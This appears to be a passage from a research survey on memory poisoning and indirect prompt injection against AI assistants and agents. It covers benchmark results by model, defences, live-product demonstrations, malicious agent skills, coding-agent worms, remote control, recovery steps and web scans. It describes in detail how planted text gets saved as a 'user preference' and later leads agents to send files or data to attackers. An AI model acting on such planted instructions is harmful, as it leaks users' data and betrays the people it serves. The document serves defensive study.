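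In the later session, the harness puts the sentence with everything else it has stored about the employee. In the conversation tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, this information went in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. Text that entered with the lowest authority therefore returns with nearly the highest. The model's training to respect its user's saved preferences, as a good assistant should, now helps the attacker.

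In the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of planted claims about actions when it controlled its own memory. But when such a claim was already in its context as a memory and the user asked for something related, it acted on the claim 60% of the time. Claims meant to make an agent send out private data were among the hardest to get saved, but once they were stored, every model used them more often than any other category. Models apparently treat a wish as suspicious in a stranger's document but as ordinary in the user's own profile. A record of where each memory came from, which the model could not alter, would address the cause and belongs with the design measures discussed later.

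### How often models saved the claims

Pulipaka and colleagues' test set has 700 pairs, each with a document and a claim an attacker might want saved. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings and code. The claims in 500 pairs were meant to change how the assistant talked to its user, for example by inventing a preference for some brand. The claims in the other 200 were meant to change what an agent did, such as where it sent files. A write counted only if another language model judged that the saved memory carried the attacker's meaning.

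| Model | Conversation, own memory tool | Conversation, external manager | Actions, own memory tool | Actions, external manager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

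The external manager lowered the rate in every case. It receives only the user's request and the assistant's reply, not the document, so a planted claim gets into memory only if the assistant repeats it in the reply and the manager then saves it. This protection depends heavily on which model is used as the manager. Changing that model alone altered the overall write rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

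The researchers got these rates with attack text that they had refined automatically against other models. In a test of a simpler attack from earlier work, using the models' own memory tools, DeepSeek V4-Pro saved the attack's conversational claims 79.0% of the time, while GPT-5.4 saved them only 3.0% of the time. An attacker would therefore have needed very little skill to plant claims in DeepSeek's memory, but some skill to plant them in GPT-5.4's.

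The software around the model, or harness, had as much influence as the model. In a smaller test with 100 pairs, the researchers ran several models under imitations of one another's products, changing the developer's instructions, the memory tool and the way documents reached the model. GPT-5.5 saved 97% of the claims in a ChatGPT-like setting, 3% in a Claude-like one and 1% in a Gemini-like one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 36% in the Claude-like setting and 77% in the ChatGPT-like one. The attack text was the same in every setting, and an attacker could have adapted it to each, so the lowest figures probably understate the risk in those harnesses. Some of the imitations also relied on leaked or reconstructed instructions. Even so, the differences between models in the table above partly reflect the harnesses they ran in.

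### Related and unrelated requests

For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues took 400 of the claims, placed each in memory and started a new session without the original document. Half of the new requests concerned the claim's subject. The conversational tests lasted three to six turns, and the agent tests used a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, the open-source agent from the Cline case.

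An external manager chose which memories to load. It retrieved 90% to 98% of the planted claims when the request was related to them, depending on the model and the kind of claim. When the request was unrelated, it retrieved 3% to 8% of the conversational claims and 13% to 18% of the claims about actions.

Relevance made just as much difference to whether models used the claim once they had it. With related requests, conversational claims influenced 42% (GPT-5.4) to 85% (DeepSeek V4-Pro) of sessions, and claims about actions influenced 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). With unrelated requests, the rates fell to 0% to 6% for conversational claims and 6% to 17% for claims about actions. This is probably because a relevant memory lets a model do what the attacker wants while still appearing to serve the user. For example, the model files the contract but also sends a copy to the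 outside address.

An attacker can partly overcome this dependence on relevance by choosing a claim about something the employee is bound to do eventually. For as long as the memory stays in the store, each related request is also another chance for the assistant to retrieve it.

Retrieval by similarity removed some of the protection. The tested system always loaded the five memories most similar to the request, out of a store of 40 to 60. A random choice of five would include a given memory about 8% to 13% of the time. The system loaded planted claims about actions at least 98% of the time, even for unrelated requests, because requests and standing instructions to an agent resemble each other whatever their subject. It loaded conversational claims only 3% to 6% of the time. A harness that loads every memory into every session has no selection stage.

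Most models that didn't act on a planted memory carried on with the task without mentioning it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often refused openly. Saying nothing avoids the harm that day, but the planted claim stays in the memory store and the employee doesn't know it's there.

### Multiplying the stages

With an external manager and claims about actions, the chance that a planted claim gets through all the stages and affects a related request is about

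$$0.055 \times 0.94 \times 0.60 \approx 3\%$$

for Claude Sonnet 4.6, against

$$0.825 \times 0.95 \times 0.80 \approx 63\%$$

for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Almost all of this twentyfold difference arises when the memory is written. Retrieval hardly separates the models, and Claude's lower rate of use accounts for only a factor of 1.3.

Pulipaka and colleagues also followed individual claims through every stage and reported how many succeeded. The table compares those results with the figures from multiplying the stages' separate success rates.

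| Model | Written | Retrieved | Used | Product | Coupled result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% | Not reported |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 51% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 50% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 50% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% | 3.0% |

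The coupled results range from 3.0% to 66.0%, and for four of the five models they are well above the products. The two calculations seem to describe different systems. An external manager retrieved the memories in both, but for those four models the write rates behind the coupled results are between 65% and 83%, closer to the rates when the models used their own memory tools. The products are therefore the better guide to an assistant in which an external manager both writes and retrieves memories.

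For Claude, the two figures agree largely by accident. In the coupled result, Claude wrote only three of 100 claims, and the manager retrieved and the model used all three. Three successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The product may also be inaccurate, because the researchers, to have enough cases, measured Claude's use of memories on claims that it would mostly have refused to write. The few it would write may differ from the rest.

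### Why 24 out of 25 is not a success rate

The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the live websites. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude, running Sonnet 4.6, each saved the planted claim in 24 of 25 cases. Kimi saved it in 22 and Gemini in 16.

Pulipaka and colleagues picked these cases from attacks that had already succeeded against the same model in their simulation, so the 96% success rate is not the chance that any planted document will get into Claude's memory. They were testing whether the simulation behaved like the real product. If it did, nearly all the replayed attacks should have worked. On Claude's website, for example, the model accepted all six replayed claims about actions. In the simulation, it had accepted only 6.5% of such claims, and the replay didn't test the much larger number it had resisted.

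The test shows that these weaknesses exist in products people use, and that the simulation closely matched the real Claude and ChatGPT. Gemini's lower score is harder to interpret. In some runs it replied that it couldn't form memories although the feature was on, and in others it reported saving a memory that the researchers couldn't find afterwards. The live tests covered only writing to memory, so they don't show how often the products would have acted on the claims later.

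### Defences against the write

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the developer's instructions not to form memories from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a plain warning, a warning that an automatic method had improved using the attacks that got through, markers around all outside content, and the plain warning with markers. They tested each against the original attack and against a version refined with the defence switched on. An attacker would use whichever worked better, so the table gives the higher of the two write rates, for conversational claims and the models' own memory tools. The figures without a defence are for the original attack only.

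| Model | No defence | Plain warning | Improved warning | Markers | Warning and markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 2.6% | 84.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 15.2% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 98.8% | 64.6% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 96.6% | 25.2% | 78.8% | 68.2% |

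No defence worked for every model. The improved warning held the original attack to 6.2% on Kimi and 0.4% on DeepSeek, but those rates rose to 64.6% and 25.2% against the adapted attack. With a plain warning of a few sentences, Gemini went from saving most of the planted claims to saving none, so the defence is clearly worth having for that model. Neither warning stopped the models from saving what users themselves asked them to save.

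Even the low figures may understate the risk. In a further test with markers, moving the planted text elsewhere in the document raised Kimi's rate for conversational claims from 3% to as much as 61%. GPT-5.5's rate never rose above 8%.

Filters in front of the model often miss claims that contain no instruction. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors designed for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory poisoning made it slightly worse overall.

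Another option is to check each memory just before storing it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases in *MemPoison* and found that such checks stopped many single entries that were obviously harmful. The checks were much less reliable when the attacker spread a claim over several harmless-looking entries, or planted one that took effect only in a later situation, because the checker sees one entry at a time and that entry may be harmless when it is stored. Without defences, planted memories changed the models' final behaviour in 55% to 67% of cases. GPT-5 had the highest rate, even though it was the most accurate of the ten models on clean tasks.

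### Agents that write and read more freely

*MPBench*, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, compares two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. Across 3,240 test cases, it records whether the agent wrote the planted instruction to memory and, if it did, whether the instruction affected a related request in a later session.

| Agent | Written | Later acted on, if written |
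| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% |
| HERMES | 66.67% | 64.70% |

These rates are averages over five classes of attack for OpenClaw and six for HERMES, which can also turn experience into skills. Multiplying the rates within each class and then averaging the products gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the agents' design. HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it starts condensing its memory at only 2,200 characters, which hostile text can easily reach. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves from its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The saving policy made the biggest difference for false statements that merely looked worth knowing, which HERMES saved 64.5% of the time and OpenClaw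 8.3%.

Developers have good reasons to make an agent remember more, because users then have less to explain on long projects. The benchmark results suggest that this also makes the agent less secure. The comparison used only one model, so the size of the effect on others is unclear. For email, chat and web pages, the benchmark also gave the agent the hostile text in a labelled block, with a note that it was untrusted, instead of letting the agent fetch it. Agents in ordinary use often get no such note.

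### When legitimate memories get in the way

The best-known figures on memory poisoning are higher than any of these averages. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA, which got its records into memory 98.2% of the time and produced the wrong behaviour in 76.8% of later test queries. The 76.8% already accounts for failed writes, so the two figures shouldn't be multiplied.

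MINJA attacks a different kind of memory. Some agents store each past query with the reasoning that answered it, then retrieve the most similar entries as worked examples for the next query. In one test, the attacker was an ordinary user of a hospital agent that looked up patient records. The attacker's queries led the agent to store examples that confused one patient's identifier with another's. When someone else asked about the first patient, the agent followed the examples and returned the second patient's data.

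This attack requires users to share a memory. Dong and colleagues argue that shared stores are common, and that where memory isn't shared, an attacker could take over the victim's account. The second argument is weak for something like the office assistant, because someone who controls the employee's account can read her mail directly. A planted memory might still be useful to him after she changes her password, though.

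The stores in these tests also started nearly empty, with at most four records. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a hospital agent that already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to 0% with Llama-3.1-8B. The legitimate records resembled the later query more closely than the planted ones, so they filled most of the three example slots.

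Success rose again, to 38% and 27.27%, when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three. The memory held six original records and four planted ones, so the agent was probably reading all of them. The re-test was small, with 50 wordings of the attack but only one pair of patients. MINJA's own results on the same kind of data are similar. When the number of ordinary queries went from 25 to 100, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% in one set of hospital records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% in another, and it stayed near 98% in a shopping task.

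So a busy hospital system is probably much harder to poison than one would expect from MINJA's headline figures. This is less reassuring for a personal assistant, because the hospital agent had correct records that contradicted the planted ones, while the employee has probably never told her assistant where *not* to send signed contracts. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, existing memories made little difference to whether most models saved a planted claim. When the request was related to the planted claims, retrieval by similarity also found at least 90% of them among 40 to 60 memories.

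Sunil and colleagues tried to protect the assistant's memory by having a model score how trustworthy each new entry was. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries it considered, so no attacks were stored but the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, all with perfect scores, and 54 of them were attacks.

### Demonstrations on commercial products

Security researchers have planted malicious entries in the memories of several commercial products. In September 2024, Johann Rehberger showed in ChatGPT's Mac application that a web page or document could get ChatGPT to save an instruction to send the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI blocked the route he used to extract the data, but untrusted text could still cause ChatGPT to save memories.

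In February 2025, Rehberger got Google's Gemini to store false facts about a user from a document she had asked it to summarise. Instructions planted in the document made Gemini save the facts after the user gave an ordinary reply, such as "yes", so that the request to save seemed to come from her. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. The user's main safeguard was a notice that Gemini displayed when it saved something. Of the attacks that Dash and colleagues tried on OpenClaw, this type had the highest rate of writing to memory, at 67.89%.

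In October 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described its attack on the session summaries of a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock, a service for making AI agents. A hostile web page got its instructions into the summary of one session, and in later sessions the assistant sent the user's booking details to an outside server. Unit 42 did not regard this as a flaw in Bedrock itself. Amazon said customers could prevent the attack by turning on protections that the service already offered.

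In January 2026, the security company Radware published ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT users who had connected accounts such as Gmail. It used saved memories to keep influencing the assistant in later conversations. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses after an earlier attack, ShadowLeak, so ZombieAgent made ChatGPT leak data one character at a time by choosing which prepared addresses to open. OpenAI had fixed this in December 2025 by restricting which links ChatGPT would open.

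Dash and colleagues list the Gemini and Bedrock cases as real-world incidents, but researchers carried out the attack in all four cases. OpenAI's two fixes dealt mainly with how data left, so they would not stop a planted memory that changes which supplier the assistant recommends.

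## Persistence outside memory, remote control and removal

Deleting a poisoned memory may not end a compromise. Planted text can also survive in other material the harness rereads, and an attacker can use the first session to gain access that does not depend on the assistant.

| Where the influence survives | Who can write it | When it takes effect again | Would the user see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
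| Instruction and settings files of coding agents | Anyone who can change the project, malware on the computer, the agent itself | When a session starts or the project opens | Only by opening the file |
| Installed skills and extensions | The publisher | When a request matches what the skill is for | The name, but seldom the contents |
| Scheduled tasks | The agent, or any program with the user's permissions | At set times, with no chat open | Only in the list of tasks |
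| Shared documents, emails and invitations | Anyone who can edit, send or invite | Whenever a search returns them | Yes, unless the text is hidden, but she may never open them |
| Access grants | The agent, using the user's permissions | Whenever the attacker uses them | Only in the account's security or sharing settings |

In the simplest case, the supplier's shared document stays in its folder, and its planted text enters the context each time the assistant's search returns it. An access grant might be a rule that forwards the employee's mail, or a folder shared with an outside address. The Instagram attackers gained similar access when Meta's assistant let them reset passwords, because they could then log in without the assistant.

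### Files that coding agents load at the start

Coding agents read certain files whenever they start. Some contain instructions for the model, such as how a team formats its code. Others contain settings for the harness and can list commands to run. According to the security company Tenable, developers use such commands in Claude Code and Gemini CLI to set up their environment, load credentials and check tool versions. Malware can add its own command, which the harness runs without involving the model, so making the model more resistant to prompt injection would not help.

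Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes a worm that did this, starting from a stolen account on the npm registry. When a developer opened an infected project in Claude Code, the settings file started a program that looked for credentials in more than 80 environment variables and 130 file locations, without showing anything in the terminal. Tenable found that the worm also searched the developer's home directory for the settings files of known AI tools and added its command there.

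Hades, a later worm of the same family, used a stolen GitHub token to add such files to every project its victim could change. A developer who cleans her own computer can therefore get the files back the next time she downloads one of those projects. Fogel (2026) reports that Hades reached 73 Microsoft repositories in June 2026. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) reports that another wave in August added files to every branch it could reach. Branches are parallel versions of a project, so cleaning only the main one would leave the others infected.

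### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

A *skill* is a package that equips an agent for some task, with a file of written instructions and often scripts. In OpenClaw, a skill can use the agent's tools and data. HERMES writes some of its own skills. OpenClaw users can install other people's skills from ClawHub, a marketplace where anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish in early 2026, according to *ASTELD* (2026).

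On 1 February 2026, the company Koi Security disclosed a campaign of malicious ClawHub skills, which became known as ClawHavoc. Many of the skills showed fake error messages that led users to install Atomic Stealer, a program that collects browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that the attackers chose names resembling those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings. Other security groups soon published their own counts of malicious skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and OpenClaw itself later did the same.

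| Who counted | Skills examined | Method | Malicious | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi Security | 2,857 | Audit | 341 | 12% |
| Antiy CERT | Not given | Extension of Koi's analysis | At least 1,184 | Unknown |
| Bitdefender | More than 10,700 | Scan | More than 824 | About 8% |
| Snyk | 3,984, some from another registry | Scan, then manual review | 76 | 2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | Program analysis, test runs, manual review | 627 | 0.9% |
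| OpenClaw | 67,453 | Three scanners, then a verdict by an AI agent | 206 | 0.3% |

The share of malicious skills could have fallen without attackers losing interest, because the marketplace grew more than twentyfold between Koi's audit and the snapshot that Zhao and colleagues took on 20 April, and ClawHub was removing malicious skills. The counts also measure uploads, and two accounts had published 88% of the malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. Snyk's count of 76 is a minimum because, according to *Technical Report* (2026), the reviewers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. They also counted copies published under new names separately. None of these figures measures the chance that a particular user installed a malicious skill, which depends on what people download.

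Zhao and colleagues used the most careful method of the six. Their program translated each skill's written instructions into simple operations, such as reading a file or sending data, and traced how these connected with the skill's scripts. In their example, apparently written as a test, a skill for editing presentations tells the agent to run a "backup" after each edit, and the backup script uploads the file to an outside server. The instruction looks routine by itself, and the script could be legitimate if the user wanted an upload. The program flagged 2,473 skills, and the team confirmed 627 of them after running them and reviewing the results by hand. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry, all labelled malicious or suspicious.

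Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined 98,380 skills from two registries other than ClawHub. They ran 4,287 suspicious ones in isolated environments containing fake credentials and confirmed 157 as malicious, 54.1% of them from one attacker. The registries removed all 157. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer before doing harm could have gone undetected.

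*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes malicious skills that left other hidden skills behind and skills that registered the agent with an outside control server. In the early ClawHub campaigns, Unit 42 found skills that posed as automatic updaters and created scheduled jobs that kept the attacker connected after the user removed the skill.

### What ClawHub changed

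The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported that ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, in February 2026. VirusTotal's language model reads the whole package, including the written instructions. ClawHub automatically approves skills that VirusTotal judges benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw called this "not a silver bullet", because a skill can use ordinary language that matches no known malware to direct an agent to do harm. Hostile text can also mislead a language model that reads it.

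Unit 42 found five malicious skills that got past screening between February and May. Two led users or agents to install programs that stole data. A third escaped detection by using a file too large for some scanners to process. Of the other two, one made money from the agent's advice and the other had agents pool cryptocurrency for the publisher's benefit. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

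In June, ClawHub announced that it would check each skill before publishing it and attach a card recording who published it, what it can do and what the checks found. It also added a scanner from NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions and mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. The scanners hardly agree. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that OpenClaw finally judged malicious, while NVIDIA's scanner flagged nearly half of all skills but only 14 of those 206. OpenClaw says the scanners look for different risks, which is plausible because a skill can have broad powers without being malware. An AI agent gives the final verdict, and the scanners' results can't show how often that verdict is right.

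### Remote control

Money-radar, one of the skills that Unit 42 found, offered advice on banks and brokers. Before answering any financial question, it had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products, with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, and rescanning the skill would not reveal the change because the skill's own files stayed the same.

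This is a mild form of *remote control*, which combines persistence with a repeated fetch of new instructions. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the fetching in 2023 on a model that they had already compromised. Let $m$ be the planted text, $U_t$ the user's request in session $t$, and $G$ the model. Without a fetch, the response is

$$y_t = G(U_t, m),$$

and the attacker has to decide what $m$ should achieve before he plants it. With a fetch, the response becomes

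$$y_t = G(U_t, m, c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is whatever the attacker has put at the agreed address by then. The planted text now only has to tell the model where to look. The attacker could ask for the employee's contacts on Monday, study them, and choose what to steal on Tuesday.

A defender who finds $m$ may never learn what the assistant did, because the attacker can replace the earlier instructions. But the repeated requests make the attack easier to notice, and blocking one address can cut the attacker off.

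### How far attacks get along the kill chain

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues divide attacks on connected models into seven stages. In computer security, a *kill chain* is a sequence of steps an intruder takes towards a goal. The researchers applied their seven stages to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column counts the entries in their table of cases.

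| Stage | What happens | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial access | Planted text enters the context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes the model's refusals or other restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model looks for data and tools within reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The planted text survives for later use | 17 |
| Command and control | The model repeatedly fetches new instructions | 2 |
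| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, takes money or does other harm | 36 |

Attackers can skip stages, so all 36 cases reach the last stage even though only two include remote control. No case covers more than five stages. The table shows 22 cases with at least four stages, though the paper also gives totals of 15 and 21.

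The figure for persistence is rather generous. In nine of the 17 cases, a message or document stays where the attacker put it until a search returns it. EchoLeak is counted as persistent for this reason, although it needed only one email and one question. Only six cases use memory or another store that the application loads without a search.

The clearest case of remote control is ZombAI, a demonstration from October 2024 that saved an instruction in ChatGPT's memory telling it to keep fetching commands from GitHub. The other case, Reprompt, affected Microsoft Copilot in January 2026 but lasted only one session. It therefore does not meet the paper's own definition of persistence, which requires a compromise to survive across sessions.

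Remote control through planted text may be rare partly because an attacker who can run code has better options. In at least two of the 36 cases, the planted text led an agent to run ordinary malware, which then maintained the attacker's access and control without using the model. Clearing the assistant's memory would not remove that malware.

### SesameOp used the provider but deceived no model

SesameOp can look similar in a network log, but no language model processes its commands. Microsoft (2025) discovered this malware in July 2025 while investigating intruders who had been inside an organisation's network for several months. The malware used OpenAI's Assistants interface to collect encrypted commands, ran them itself, and returned the results through the same interface. OpenAI disabled the account the malware used and found that it had not used any of the company's models.

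SesameOp was therefore not an intrusion through a connected model. It didn't require the victim to have an AI assistant, and a model that was harder to deceive would have made no difference. The intruders benefited because connections to OpenAI look normal in many companies. Microsoft published a search that lists the programs making such connections and the number of devices on which each does so, which can help a defender notice an unfamiliar program.

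### Removing a compromise from the office assistant

Suppose the office assistant can also schedule tasks and share folders. A supplier's document leads it to save the false claim about the employee's wishes, create a weekly task and share a folder with an outside address. Weeks later, the employee discovers that the assistant has been sending signed contracts to that address.

Ending the chat clears the context but leaves the memory, the task and the shared folder in place. Traces of the context may also remain. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 63 cases in which the harness had discarded part of a session. In 25 of them, data left on the server that ran the model still changed a protected decision, even though the new request no longer contained the discarded text.

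Changing her password would keep out someone who had learned it, but this attacker never needed it. The change may leave existing tokens valid, and it certainly doesn't delete a memory. If she disconnects her mailbox and later reconnects it, the assistant will follow the old note with a new token. A newer model would read the same note too, and might still trust it as her own preference. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns against assuming that replacing the model ends the incident. Its advice on recovery, applied to her case, comes to roughly this:

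1. Stop the assistant and its scheduled tasks, block its outgoing connections, and make shared storage read-only.
2. Copy the logs, memories, standing instructions, skills, tool descriptions and tasks before changing them. Deleting the bad memory first could destroy the evidence of when it appeared.
3. Revoke the assistant's tokens, along with any forwarding rules, shared links and connected programs that she doesn't recognise.
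4. Rebuild the assistant from copies known to be good. Reinstall skills from fixed versions, and check startup commands and scheduled tasks individually.
5. Restore access gradually, after testing whether the assistant still misbehaves.

An OpenClaw user may have many credentials to replace. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, reports that a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed on the internet and could read credentials for connected applications from the configuration file. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells users to stop the program and close its exposure before replacing credentials. This order matters with a worm like Hades, which Fogel found could start erasing data if someone carelessly revoked the stolen token, so infected computers should be isolated first.

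Restoring a backup is quicker than rebuilding, but it is reliable only if the attacker couldn't reach the backup. In the experiments reported in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), protected backups allowed recovery from all eight attacks tested, while backups the agent could reach failed when the attack destroyed them too. Restoring also deleted a legitimate change that the researchers had made since the backup. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a harness that includes memory in its backups and restores the latest one when it detects an attack. That works if the attack is detected at once, but the latest backup probably contains a claim planted weeks ago, so the employee needs one from before she opened the supplier's document.

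A clean-up can miss a lot even when there is no attacker. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed unwanted software after reading ordinary content. A supervising agent removed the main package and sent a correction, and the first agent acknowledged the new policy. But 107 skill folders remained, and 17 of the original skills were missing from the agent's index. A full review fixed both problems three days after the incident. The employee should also inspect the memory store and account settings directly, because the assistant's assurance that it has forgotten something is weak evidence that it has.

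To find everything, the employee needs records that the assistant can't alter. The most useful are logs of each tool call with its arguments and result, and a history of memory writes showing the session and source of each one. Auth0, which sells login software, also recommends listing the agent's permissions, integrations and stored memories. With these records, an investigator can trace the false claim to the session that saved it and see that the supplier's document was in the context at the time. The investigator can then check every task and access grant created since, and every message sent in sessions that loaded the claim. The employee would then know which contracts had left the company, though she couldn't get them back by changing the assistant. Without the records, she would have to treat every change since the compromise as suspect, and she might not know when the compromise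 began.

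## How often such intrusions happen in practice

Nobody knows how often outsiders get into systems through connected models. Security companies and researchers have published many figures, but most of these figures measure something else, such as successful attacks in tests or suspicious sentences on web pages. The evidence falls into four kinds, and news reports often present one kind as another.

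| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory success rates | How often particular models obey particular attacks | How often anyone tries those attacks |
| Demonstrations on live products | That an attack worked on a product people use | Whether anyone besides the researchers used it |
| Planted text found in the wild | That someone is trying, and roughly what they want | Whether any model read the text or obeyed it |
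| Confirmed harm to victims | That an attack succeeded, and what it did | How many other attacks nobody noticed |

Laboratory rates vary widely with the set-up. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, tested one unprotected email summariser, and hidden text hijacked it in every run. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing planted instructions collected online. The models followed them in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The two results are compatible because Gibney chose a text that would work on that program, while Khodayari and colleagues drew theirs at random from those people had put on the web. Khodayari and colleagues' models also had no tools, so the worst outcome in the 81 runs was a bad summary.

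Researchers continue to demonstrate attacks on live products. In January 2026, Willison wrote about a flaw in Superhuman, an email program, that let data leak through an image address on an approved Google domain, much as in EchoLeak. He had earlier described an attack on Google's coding tool Antigravity, in which a doctored online guide could make Gemini collect a programmer's credentials and send them out through a browser. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and quickly fixed the flaw, but that doesn't show whether criminals had already exploited it.

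Too few cases of harm have been confirmed to estimate how often these intrusions happen. The Cline compromise is the clearest case in which planted text probably led to unwanted software on real users' computers. The Meta takeovers hurt far more people, but a missing check explains them better than injection does.

### What the web scans found

The most informative scan comes from Khodayari and colleagues, academic and independent researchers who do not sell security products. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public web archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Of the 27,860 matches, more than half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

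That is about one page in 124,000. An assistant that opened 50 random pages a day would find one about every seven years. But real assistants don't choose pages at random, and attackers can make their pages easier to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler, one a payment scam posing as software documentation and the other an imitation of a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first raised their pages' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them.

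Khodayari and colleagues added results from two services that index internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 planted texts. They then sorted the texts by aim, and some texts had more than one.

| Aim of the planted text | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Make the model produce garbage | 8,469 |
| Keep AI systems from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
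| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Run a damaging command | 157 |
| Steal data | 13 |

At most 170 of these texts, about 1%, were attempts to steal data or get a damaging command run. Site operators themselves wrote 81% of the texts in the Common Crawl sample, and many apparently wanted to annoy or repel the programs that copy their pages. A site owner who makes a scraper print random numbers has carried out an indirect prompt injection, but "intruder" is too strong a word for him.

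Google scanned several editions of the same archive. Its program looked for known phrases, Gemini judged the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results. The scan turned up pranks, advertising, attempts to deter AI agents and a small number of attempts at theft or destruction, most of which looked like experiments. Google concluded that attackers had not yet used the published research on a large scale. It also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether the rise was from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

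Security vendors' reports sound more alarming, partly because they classify texts by what the writer asked for. In March 2026 Unit 42 described twelve cases and gave percentages for everything its systems had detected, but no total. Instructions to destroy data made up 14.2%. A sentence on a personal website telling AI readers to delete their database is classified as critical, whether or not any agent with a database visits the site. Unit 42's strongest case is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount, which contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. That many attempts suggests the writer was serious, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use.

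Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten examples that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four common phrases. He considers them proof that attackers are using the technique. Some look more like jokes by the site's owner than attacks, including an instruction to mention cows in summaries and another that its author had labelled "AI funnies". The example he classifies as theft of an access key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so the page may well be a puzzle. A page with instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal appears in both Sewani's and Unit 42's reports, so adding up the vendors' findings would count it twice.

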